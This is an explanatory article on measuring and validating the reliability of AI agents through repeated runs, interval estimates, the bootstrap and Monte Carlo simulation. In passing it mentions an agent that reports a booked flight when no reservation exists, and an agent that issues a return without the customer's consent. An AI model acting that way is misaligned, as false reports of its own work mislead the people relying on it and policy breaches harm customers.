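# Simulation-based validation of reliability estimates for autonomous AI agents

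## What a reliability figure for an AI agent states

An AI agent is an AI model together with the tools and software it uses to carry out tasks with many steps, such as finding an order, checking a rule and sending a payment. Some agents work with a person who reviews each result. Others act on their own, so how often they fail matters in practice. Reliability is usually reported as a number, such as the share of test tasks the agent completes. Testers can produce such numbers through simulation, by running the agent in an artificial environment with invented customers and practice databases, or by running a statistical model in its place. They can also use simulation to help check the numbers, by trying the estimation method on made-up data for which they already know the right answer.

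A run is one attempt by the agent at one task, from start to success or failure, and a trace is the recorded sequence of its steps. A grader (a program, a model or a person) decides whether the run succeeded. The pass rate is the probability that a run succeeds or, in a test, the observed share of runs that succeeded. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, notes that an agent's score measures the model together with its harness, the software that handles the model's tool calls and returns the results. It also notes that the closing message of a trace does not prove the outcome, since an agent can report a booked flight when the database holds no reservation.

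### Pass rate, pass^k and pass@k

For example, a tester might give a shop's refund agent 100 tasks and run it 8 times on each, for 800 runs in total. Suppose the agent always solves 80 of the tasks and solves each of the other 20 half the time, so its true pass rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. The tester doesn't know this and sees only whether each run succeeded. The fraction of successful runs will be close to 0.90 but usually not exactly 0.90, and interval formulas estimate how close.

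Two further measures describe repeated attempts. Averaged over tasks, pass^k is the probability that all k runs at a task succeed, and pass@k is the probability that at least one does. Programmers used pass@k first, for settings where a test can pick out the one working solution among several. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench* for work such as customer service, where every customer needs the right result the first time. If the agent solves task i with probability pᵢ and its runs are independent, pass^k is the average of pᵢᵏ over the tasks, and pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.

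The table compares the refund agent with an imaginary "even" agent that solves every task 90% of the time.

| k | Refund agent, pass^k | Even agent, pass^k | Refund agent, pass@k | Even agent, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.850 | 0.810 | 0.950 | 0.990 |
| 4 | 0.813 | 0.656 | 0.988 | 0.9999 |
| 8 | 0.801 | 0.430 | 0.999 | above 0.9999 |

The two agents have the same pass rate on a single run. Over eight runs, the refund agent passes all eight on 80% of tasks, and the even agent does so on 43%. Raising an overall pass rate to the power k therefore gives the correct pass^k only when every task is equally hard for the agent. Anthropic illustrates pass^k with this calculation (a 75% pass rate over three runs gives about 42%) and describes it as falling to zero by ten runs, but the refund agent's pass^k never falls below 80%.

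Real agents also tend to have a mixture of settled and unsettled tasks. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, had a pass rate of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 2%. *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, is even closer to the refund example. It ran one mid-range model five times on 32 scenarios, and the model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 19.3% of single runs but only 13.8% of five-run sequences. Of the 24 tasks it passed at least once, it passed 12 every time.

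### What has to accompany the number

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. For an agent, the conditions include at least the task mix and the time or step limit, and the evidence applies to only one version of the agent.

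The task mix is how often each kind of task occurs in a test or in real use. Reliability engineers call the mix in real use the operational profile. Suppose the refund agent's 20 uncertain tasks all involve two orders at once, and half of the shop's real requests do too. The agent would then succeed on 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% of real requests. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) expresses a population pass rate as the average of the agent's success probabilities on individual tasks, weighted by how often each task occurs, so changing the weights changes the rate. More runs do not correct an unrepresentative mix. Using 8,000 runs instead of 800 would make the estimate of 0.90 more precise, but it would still be the wrong figure for this shop.

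Time limits can affect scores as much. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, studied Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands to a computer. At the standard time limit, the model GPT 5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in one harness, Codex, than in another, Terminus-2. Extending the limit to 32 times its normal length removed most of that gap, which suggests that the model scored lower in Terminus-2 mainly because it was slower there. More than half of all failed runs had run out of time. Step limits have a similar effect. In *SceneActBench* (2026), a test of agents in three-dimensional scenes, raising the limit from 10 steps to 150 increased overall scores by 12 to 27.7 points and changed the ranking of the agents. Memory and processor allowances also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic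 coding evals* (2026) reports a 6-point difference on Terminal-Bench between the tightest and the most generous allowance, with the same model, harness and tasks.

What counts as failure depends on the grader, and graders can wrongly fail an agent or wrongly pass it. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks. The most common was a mismatch between instructions and test; one test required the agent to leave a database file identical byte for byte, a condition missing from the instructions. Fixing the defects changed individual agents' scores by up to 12 points, although the order of the 19 agents barely changed. A ranking can therefore hold up even when the absolute figures, including reliability estimates, are wrong. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their grader, which compares the final database with the correct one and looks for required facts in the agent's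 replies, can pass an agent that broke the shop's policy by issuing a return without the customer's explicit consent. Evaluators must decide whether such a violation is a failure before they count failures.

The version of the agent covers its model, instructions, tools and harness. Pan and colleagues want any change to these to be documented and the affected parts retested, because the old evidence may no longer hold. Among completed attempts that cleared a minimum hurdle, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes about 46% of the variance in scores to the configuration and the other 54% to differences between runs of the same configuration. A single run of a new version is therefore weak evidence of whether it is better than the old one.

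With these details, a tester can make an assurance claim, which is a statement that a system's failure rate is below a given level, with a given confidence and under stated conditions. For example, a tester might claim with 95% confidence that version 3 of the refund agent, allowed 30 steps, fails on fewer than 15% of requests in last year's mix, where any wrong payment or breach of policy is a failure. "The agent is 90% reliable" is too vague to be true or false. Supporting the longer statement requires an assurance argument.

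### What a single pass rate leaves out

Even a carefully specified pass rate treats all failures alike. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures between them:

- Consistency: whether repeated runs of the same task end the same way, follow similar steps and use similar resources.
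- Robustness: whether performance holds up when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user rephrases the request.
- Predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success, and whether it is less confident on the tasks it fails.
- Safety: how often the agent breaks set rules, and how much harm follows when it does.

Their measure of outcome consistency gives each task a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeed. A task that always or never succeeds scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. With the true probabilities, the refund agent scores 0.80 and the even agent 0.64, although their pass rates are identical. An owner who finds out which 20 of the refund agent's tasks are uncertain can send those to a person, but the even agent has no such subset.

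Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. From τ-bench, they used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times, with a limit of ten minutes on GAIA and five on τ-bench. They also ran the agents with reworded instructions, altered data formats and artificial tool faults.

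Over those two years, accuracy rose steadily, while the overall reliability score rose only slightly, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and average success, improved noticeably, and the newest models broke fewer rules, but outcome consistency stayed low. On GAIA, models did not get better at predicting which tasks they would fail, and some recent ones were worse. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

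The trend in the overall score may look flatter than it would under other weights. The score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and two of the three robustness measures were already near their maximum, so they had little room to improve. Safety did improve, but Rabanser and colleagues report it separately so that averaging does not hide rare, severe failures. The results also come from only one harness per benchmark. The finding of low consistency seems more secure, because measuring consistency with only five runs tends to overstate it. A task that the agent solves half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

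Perhaps the most obvious omission from a pass rate is the severity of failures. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. One occasionally misnames a folder, and the other has twice permanently deleted shared documents. Similarly, the refund agent's pass rate would be 0.90 whether the failing tenth of its runs were requests for more information or payments to strangers.

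### Monte Carlo simulation and its three uses

Monte Carlo simulation estimates a quantity by drawing many random cases and averaging the results. *Monte Carlo Simulation for Reliability and Availability Analysis* (Ahmed and Marchetti, 2024), a set of lecture slides, uses it to estimate the chance that a two-part machine stops within a year, or 8,760 hours. The machine stops as soon as either part fails. For each draw, the computer picks a random number r between 0 and 1 and turns it into a failure time, −ln(1 − r)/λ, where λ is the sum of the two parts' hourly failure rates. In 10,000 draws, the share of failure times that fell within the year was 0.9891. The machine is simple enough to have an exact formula, 1 − e^(−λt) with t = 8,760 hours, which gives 0.9895. The difference is Monte Carlo error, the part of an estimate's error that comes from drawing finitely many cases. Its typical size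 here is 0.001, and four times as many draws would halve it.

In work on agents, the same technique serves three purposes. One is to test a real agent in an artificial environment. In τ-bench, for example, the orders and the database are invented, and a simulated user (a language model playing the person the agent serves) makes the requests. Each run is a random draw, and the average over runs estimates how often this agent succeeds in this environment.

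Running a real agent thousands of times is slow and expensive, so an analyst may simulate a statistical model of it instead. For the refund agent, such a model might contain the probabilities of finding the right order, applying the right rule and recovering from a mistake, each estimated from traces. One common form is the absorbing Markov chain, in which the agent moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, until it reaches success or failure. A computer can simulate 100,000 such runs without calling the language model. The simulation estimates how reliable the agent would be if it behaved as the model assumes. The analyst can also estimate how reliability would change if, say, the order lookup failed half as often.

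Simulation can also test the estimation method itself. The analyst chooses the true pass rates in advance, for instance 80 tasks that the agent always passes and 20 that it passes half the time, which gives an overall rate of 0.90. The analyst then generates 800 results from these rates, applies the method to the results alone, and checks whether its interval contains 0.90. Repeating this thousands of times shows the method's coverage, meaning how often its intervals contain the true value. A test of a real agent cannot measure coverage because nobody knows the agent's true pass rate. Coverage estimates are also subject to Monte Carlo error, which researchers do not always consider. A review in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* found that 500 and 1,000 repetitions were common choices, and that only four of the 87 studies that reported a number justified it. At 1,000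 repetitions, an estimated coverage of 95% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 95% from 94% with any confidence.

In all three uses, the calculation may contain a mistake, or it may be correct but rest on a model that does not fit the world. Engineers call checking the calculation verification and checking the model's fit validation. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), which models organisations of people and agents, contains a thorough example of verification. A separately written program simulated 150,000 tasks in each of four environments, and its results had to agree with an exact calculation to within a small tolerance. Such agreement is good evidence against a programming error, but it does not show whether real organisations behave like the modelled ones, which would require observations of real organisations.

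The two-part machine illustrates the gap. The failure rates printed on the slide, 0.0002 and 0.005 per hour, would make a stop within the year almost certain. But the simulated probability of 0.9891 and the exact value of 0.9895 both correspond to rates one tenth of those printed. The two answers agree, presumably because both calculations used the same smaller rates, and a million more draws would not have revealed the discrepancy.

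## Estimating reliability from repeated runs

A test of 800 runs is a Monte Carlo simulation that uses the real agent, and the tester has to estimate its Monte Carlo error from the same 800 results. The simplest formulas assume that the runs are independent and share one success probability, but repeated runs on the same tasks do not fit that assumption. How much this matters depends on whether the tester wants the pass rate on these particular tasks or on the wider population of requests they represent.

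### Intervals for a single success probability

If n independent runs each succeed with probability p, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, and the observed pass rate has a standard error (the typical size of its error) of √(p(1 − p)/n). Testers do not know p, so they substitute the observed rate. For 720 successes in 800 runs, this gives √(0.9 × 0.1/800), or about 0.011. The usual 95% interval, called the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the observed rate, here from 0.879 to 0.921.

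The Wald interval works poorly for very reliable agents. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that its width shrinks to zero when every run succeeds or every run fails. After eight successes in eight runs, the interval would contain only p = 1.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its lower end is the success probability p at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time. Its upper end is the value of p at which a result at least as bad would occur 2.5% of the time. For eight successes in eight runs, the lower end solves p⁸ = 0.025, which gives 0.63, and the upper end is 1. The interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time whatever p is, but it is often wider than necessary. D'Oro and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate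 towards one half and gives 0.68 to 1 for the same eight runs. Its coverage stays close to 95% but can fall somewhat below that for some values of p.

An assurance claim needs only an upper bound on the failure rate. If the agent fails with probability q on each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 0.05 and solving for q gives approximately 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. By this result, known as the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n runs can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. A bound of 3% therefore needs about 100 clean runs, and a bound of 0.1% needs about 3,000. If the test plan allows one failure, the 0.1% bound needs about 4,700 runs. Sampling methods designed for rare failures can sometimes reduce these numbers.

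The 3,000 runs must be independent draws from the task mix, so 30 clean runs on each of 100 tasks do not qualify. Suppose 2% of customers' requests always cause the agent to fail. A random sample of 100 tasks would include none of these requests 13% of the time, and repeating the same tasks would then never reveal the failures. Without an assumption about how failures are distributed across tasks, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for customers' requests is about 3/100, the same as after one clean run on each task.

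### Variation between tasks and between runs

Milletarì and Kundu derive the error of an average pass rate in two steps. Suppose the tester draws M tasks at random from a population and runs the agent N times on each. The agent solves task i with probability pᵢ.

First, hold the tasks fixed. The observed pass rate on task i varies around pᵢ with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N. The overall rate is the average of M such independent rates, so its variance is the average of these terms divided by M. Next, let the choice of tasks vary. The overall rate then varies around the population's pass rate even if the tester knows every pᵢ exactly, because another sample of tasks would have been easier or harder. If τ² is the variance of pᵢ across the population, this part contributes τ²/M. The law of total variance says that the two parts add:

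Variance of the overall pass rate = τ²/M + w/(MN)

Here w is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the population, which is the variance of a single run within a task.

The refund agent has a success probability of 1 on 80% of tasks and 0.5 on the other 20%, so its mean is 0.9. The between-task variance τ² is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.04. The within-task variance w is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and averaging eight runs per task reduces it to 0.00625. Dividing the sum, 0.04625, by 100 tasks and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.022, twice the 0.011 from the binomial formula. The 95% interval is 0.86 to 0.94.

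With the correct standard error, the one-sided 95% bound on the agent's failure rate is 13.5%. Treating all 800 runs as independent gives 11.7%, so a tester who did this could claim a failure rate below 12% without the evidence for it. The gap between the two standard errors widens when tasks vary more. In Milletarì and Kundu's example, with 20 tasks of widely varying difficulty and 20 runs on each, the correct standard error is 0.073, while treating the runs as independent gives 0.025.

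The next table shows what the refund shop would gain from more runs and from more tasks, if new tasks came in the same proportions as the old ones.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error, these tasks only | Standard error, population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.022 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 8 | 800 | 0.008 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 80 | 8,000 | 0.003 | 0.020 |
| 200 | 4 | 800 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
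| 800 | 1 | 800 | 0.008 | 0.011 |

Running the same 100 tasks ten times as often reduces the population error only from 0.022 to 0.020, and further runs cannot bring it below 0.020. Spreading the original 800 runs over 800 tasks halves the original error. The binomial formula is correct for this design because every run uses a new task. But one run per task cannot show whether the agent is consistent, so some repetition is still worthwhile.

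The benefit of repeated runs depends on the ratio of within-task variance, w, to between-task variance, τ². Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one run per question, two runs reduce the variance by a third, six runs by five ninths, and unlimited runs by two thirds. Real agents may gain less. For one agent in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, the variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them. Running each task five times instead of once would reduce the agent's standard error by about 9% but require five times as many runs, whereas doubling the number of tasks would reduce it by 29%.

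The tester can compute the pass rate for each task, take the standard deviation of those M rates and divide it by √M. The tester does not have to estimate τ² and w separately, because the spread of the observed rates already includes the noise from runs.

### The benchmark and the population

Which error column in the table applies depends on whether the estimate must generalize beyond the tested tasks. A developer who reruns a fixed set of tests after every change may care only about the pass rate on those tests. The τ² term then disappears because the tasks are not a sample from a larger population, and more runs can make the remaining error as small as the budget allows. A shop that wants to know how the agent will do with next month's customers needs both terms. For 100 tasks and eight runs, the binomial figure of 0.011 overstates the developer's error, which is 0.008, and understates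 the shop's.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) tested a small coding agent on 128 tasks in two sessions, with four attempts at each task per session. The agent succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in the first session and 97 of 512 in the second. Across all eight attempts, it never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10, and had mixed results on 35. Because so few tasks had mixed results, the standard error from run-to-run variation alone was 1.0 percentage points, compared with 1.75 from the binomial formula. If the 128 tasks were a random sample from a population of similar tasks, the same figures would imply a standard error of about 3 points for that population. The two sessions' success rates differed by only 1.2 points, but both sessions used the same tasks, so this agreement does not show that the benchmark measured the agent's general ability that precisely.

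*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) also found that most of the uncertainty came from which tasks the benchmark included. It ran seven models five times each on 100 software-engineering tasks, and scores barely changed between runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a similar pattern for GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

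D'Oro and colleagues built an extreme case to show that a good score on fixed tasks can be almost no evidence of performance on the population of tasks. They recorded one successful run by a leading model on each task it had solved, then wrote a script that repeated the recorded clicks regardless of what was on the screen. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks that always start from the same state, the script scored 71.1% and the model 70.6%. On a benchmark that varied the data, the appearance and the starting screen, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%.

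The population formula depends on the tasks being independent random draws. Milletarì and Kundu present random sampling as a modelling assumption, but benchmark authors usually pick tasks by other means. The tasks may also be related. If 50 of the refund shop's 100 tasks were variations on one lost parcel, the test would contain far fewer than 100 independent pieces of evidence. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which adds the covariance between tasks in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times as large as the ordinary one.

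Task difficulty can also vary between benchmarks and harnesses. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted a statistical model to results on 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks. Difficulty varied about as much between benchmarks (standard deviation 2.45 on the model's scale) as between tasks in the same benchmark (2.41). The difficulty of a task also depended on the harness, with a standard deviation of 1.03. Adding tasks to a single benchmark therefore improves the estimate for that kind of task in that harness, but does not account for the variation between benchmarks.

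### Estimating pass^k and pass@k

The obvious way to estimate pass^k for one task is to raise the task's observed pass rate to the power k. This estimate is too high on average, because taking powers enlarges upward errors more than downward ones. On the refund agent's uncertain tasks, the true pass^4 is 0.5⁴, or 0.0625, but the estimate from eight runs would average 0.112.

Unbiased estimators count combinations of the runs that actually took place. If c of the n runs at a task succeeded, they are:

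- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The pass^k estimate is thus the share of all sets of k different runs in which every run succeeded. Suppose the agent succeeded in six of eight runs. The eight runs form 28 pairs. Both runs succeeded in 15 pairs, so the pass^2 estimate is 0.536, whereas squaring the pass rate would give 0.563. At least one run succeeded in 27 pairs, so the pass@2 estimate is 0.964. The tester computes these values for each task, then averages them over tasks.

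The number of runs, n, limits which k a tester can estimate. When k equals n, the pass^k estimate is the share of tasks that the agent passed every time. When k exceeds n, no unbiased estimate exists, so a tester who wants pass^8 from five runs must assume something about how success probabilities vary. Even when k is no larger than n, estimates for single tasks are very noisy. Milletarì and Kundu's exact variance formula gives a standard error of 0.12 for pass^4 on one of the uncertain refund tasks, almost twice the value being estimated. Averaging over 100 tasks helps, but the population standard error for pass^4 is still 0.038, compared with 0.022 for the ordinary pass rate, and almost all of the pass^4 error comes from the choice of tasks. All these formulas also assume that runs of the same task fail independently, which would not hold if they shared a cause of failure such as a tool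 outage.

Pass rate and pass@k can lead to different conclusions about the same change. Milletarì and Kundu compared a language model before and after extra training on about 500 business tasks in five areas. Its pass rate rose by 4 to 14.5 points in every area, but the 95% intervals for the overall change in pass@5 and pass@20 included zero. The training seems mainly to have made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes solve. Even in banking support, the area with the largest gain, the observed pass rate fell on 28 of 104 tasks.

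### The bootstrap

Formulas are hard to apply when tasks come in groups or the reported figure is more complicated than an average. The bootstrap replaces the formula with a simulation that reuses the data. For the refund agent, a computer would draw 100 tasks at random from the 100 tested, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It would compute the pass rate of this new set, repeat the process 10,000 times and report the range containing the middle 95% of the pass rates.

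*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) applies bootstrapping to METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The paper estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the agent's successes and failures. The tasks are grouped into families of similar problems, and the agent attempts each task about eight times. Each of the 10,000 bootstrap samples draws families first, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, and the curve is refitted to each sample.

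The resulting intervals are very wide. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes (METR, 2026). By March the test contained about 230 tasks in 80 families, but a METR researcher still considered the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction (METR, 2026). Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, reduced the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7. A few machine-learning research tasks, on which that model did unusually well, accounted for nearly all of the change.

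The interval reflects only the variation in whatever is resampled. Resampling only the runs gives an interval for the fixed benchmark, and in simulated tests D'Oro and colleagues found such intervals far too narrow for the population. Their own method resamples task templates, settings and runs. It keeps the benchmark's 15 apps fixed because they chose those apps deliberately, so its intervals don't apply to other apps.

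*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) resamples whole tasks, keeping each task's runs together. This is usually sufficient because the observed task results already contain the noise from runs. Resampling the runs as well counts some of that noise twice, although the effect is small for the refund agent, whose standard error would rise from 0.022 to 0.023. A more serious weakness is that a bootstrap cannot produce a failure that did not occur in the test. If all 800 runs had succeeded, every resample would also contain only successes, and the interval would have zero width. The tester would then need the rule of three, applied to tasks instead of runs.

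### Small differences between agents

Developers often report improvements of two or three points from a single run per task. To find out how much of this could be noise, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They tested three models in two harnesses at two settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations on the whole set ten times. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was typically 1.5 points.

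Some of this variation arises because language models choose their words partly at random, and a small early difference can change the rest of the run. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words). Then one run searched a single file, put its correction in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and succeeded. Setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero delayed such splits but didn't prevent them. It also changed the agent under test, and one model's pass rate in one harness fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

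Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, if an agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, a tester needs 2 passes through the benchmark per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 5 points, 9 passes to detect 2 points, and 36 to detect 1 point. These calculations cover only run-to-run noise on the same 500 tasks, so they do not show that the better agent would also score higher on another 500.

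A tester comparing two versions of an agent should compare them task by task. Suppose version 4 of the refund agent solves the 20 uncertain tasks 60% of the time instead of 50%, which raises its overall pass rate from 0.90 to 0.92. If the tester ignores that both versions attempted the same tasks, the standard error of the difference is 0.028 with eight runs per task, which is larger than the 0.02 improvement. Taking the difference on each task first reduces the error to 0.012, because the versions perform the same on the 80 easy tasks. Most of the remaining error comes from variation between runs, so more runs help here. With 32 runs per task, the error falls to 0.007, and the improvement becomes clear.

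In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that when two models are compared on the same tasks, noise from repeated runs usually exceeds noise from the choice of tasks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing the results by task and averaging over runs reduces the smallest statistically significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. The case for adding tasks rather than runs is therefore strongest when a tester is measuring one agent's reliability, and much weaker when the aim is to find the better of two similar agents.

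Even with pairing and repeated runs, moderate differences can remain unresolved. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution* (the study that redraws whole tasks) tested one unchanged agent twice, three days apart, on the retail tasks of a successor to τ-bench. The average difference was zero, but its 95% interval extended about 7 points either way. In *BC-Bench*, Sun and Hansen (2026) ran coding agents five times on 101 bugs in Microsoft's business software. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 68.5% in the Claude Code harness and 65.1% in the GitHub Copilot harness. In a paired test, a gap at least that large would arise about 7.5% of the time if neither harness had an advantage. On pass^5, GitHub Copilot led by one task, 50.5% to 49.5%.

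## Simulating a model of the agent built from its steps

Repeated runs measure how often an agent succeeds with the tasks, step limit and tools used in the test. A developer may also want to know how the agent would do on longer tasks, with twice the step limit, or with a better search tool. A model of the agent's steps, fitted to traces from a single test, can estimate this without new runs, but the estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how failures arise.

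### A constant chance of success at each step

In the simplest model, the agent has the same probability p of getting each step right, and one wrong step ends the run. The agent then completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. If p is 0.99, that probability is 0.90 for 10 steps, 0.61 for 50 and 0.37 for 100.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to show that the longest task an agent completes with probability s has ln s / ln p steps. With p = 0.99, the agent has an even chance of success at 69 steps, and raising p to 0.995 doubles this to 138. A gain in step accuracy that barely shows on a short test can therefore make a large difference on long tasks. High reliability is much harder to reach, since the agent with p = 0.99 could take only one step if it needed a 99% chance of success.

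*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same idea to METR's time-horizon data, with human working time in place of steps. If an agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of human working time, its success rate on tasks of length t is 2^(−t/T), where T is the agent's half-life, or 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the probability of success. Ord reasons that a long task consists of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task.

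The minutes in this model measure how long a task takes a person, and they don't correspond to a fixed number of agent steps. METR notes that a time horizon is not how long an agent can work on its own. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) found that document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes might need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks that take a person the same time needed 15 to 25.

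### Whether the failure rate stays constant

The half-life curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter, but it did less well at higher success rates. Under a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of about one quarter. Kwa and colleagues report that models' 80% horizons were generally a sixth to a quarter as long as their 50% horizons.

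In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the constant failure rate after a reanalysis of the data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/c)^k). Here c sets the time scale, and k determines whether the failure rate falls during a task (k below 1), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k above 1). The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

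This greatly changes predictions for high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours, a constant rate implies a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, and k = 0.6 implies about 15 seconds. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that it puts the 99% horizon about 20 times further out. The data are not enough to determine which curve is right that far from the middle.

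A falling curve may also give no information about what happens during a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half 100 minutes. For very short tasks, the combined curve implies a failure rate of 3.8% per minute. At 60 minutes, nearly all the remaining successes are on the easier tasks, and the implied rate is 0.8% per minute, even though the rate stays constant throughout each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that no curve of the usual shapes, however precisely measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

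Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. With a constant failure rate, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, and so does requiring two successful runs. Pass^2 on 30-minute tasks should therefore equal the ordinary pass rate on 60-minute tasks. This holds even if some tasks are much harder than others, as long as the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. If the failure rate rises during a task, doubling the length reduces the probability of success more than requiring a second success does, so pass^2 at 30 minutes will match the ordinary pass rate at some length below 60 minutes.

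Zhao estimates that length at about 37 minutes for GPT-5 in METR's first public release of run data, with a 95% interval from 33 to 43. The intervals for the other four leading models in that release were also below 60 minutes. Zhao used only pairs of runs from different batches for these estimates, to avoid faults shared by runs launched together. The results from the second release were weaker. The data pointed to a rising rate for three of the five leading models with enough data, but for none of ten models when Zhao used all pairs of runs and only tasks that people had been timed on. No model in either release showed a clearly falling rate.

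Zhao's method must assume that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour. The result would look the same if longer tasks were instead harder per minute. Distinguishing the two cases requires testing the same task at several lengths.

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a very simple task. They gave a model a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. When Qwen3-32B answered without reasoning first, it was almost perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors after 15 turns. The researchers then rewrote the history the models saw. With an entirely correct history, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while the largest stayed nearly perfect. Adding wrong answers to the history reduced accuracy at every size, but not in models trained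 to reason before answering.

The correct-history result applies to the formula pⁿ, which assumes that a run ends at the first error. It suggests that the failure rate rises for smaller models and stays roughly constant for the largest, at least over 100 easy turns. The effect of past errors matters for any model of an agent that can continue after a mistake.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly older models on four kinds of artificial task. A constant failure rate per step fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but the best of three shapes can still fit poorly. On a task of following a hidden chain with tool calls, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time at 8 steps. A constant rate would predict 76% at 16 steps, but the model succeeded only 13% of the time. Mittal also found that average step accuracy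 fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. This is weaker evidence of a rising failure rate than it appears, because many of the later steps were taken after an earlier error.

Mittal's projections to longer tasks do not follow from the formula. With an average step reliability of 0.61, the formula gives a success rate of 2% at 8 steps, but the paper reports 42%. Averaging separate curves for each model and task might produce a figure that high, because the model-task pairs with almost perfect steps would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

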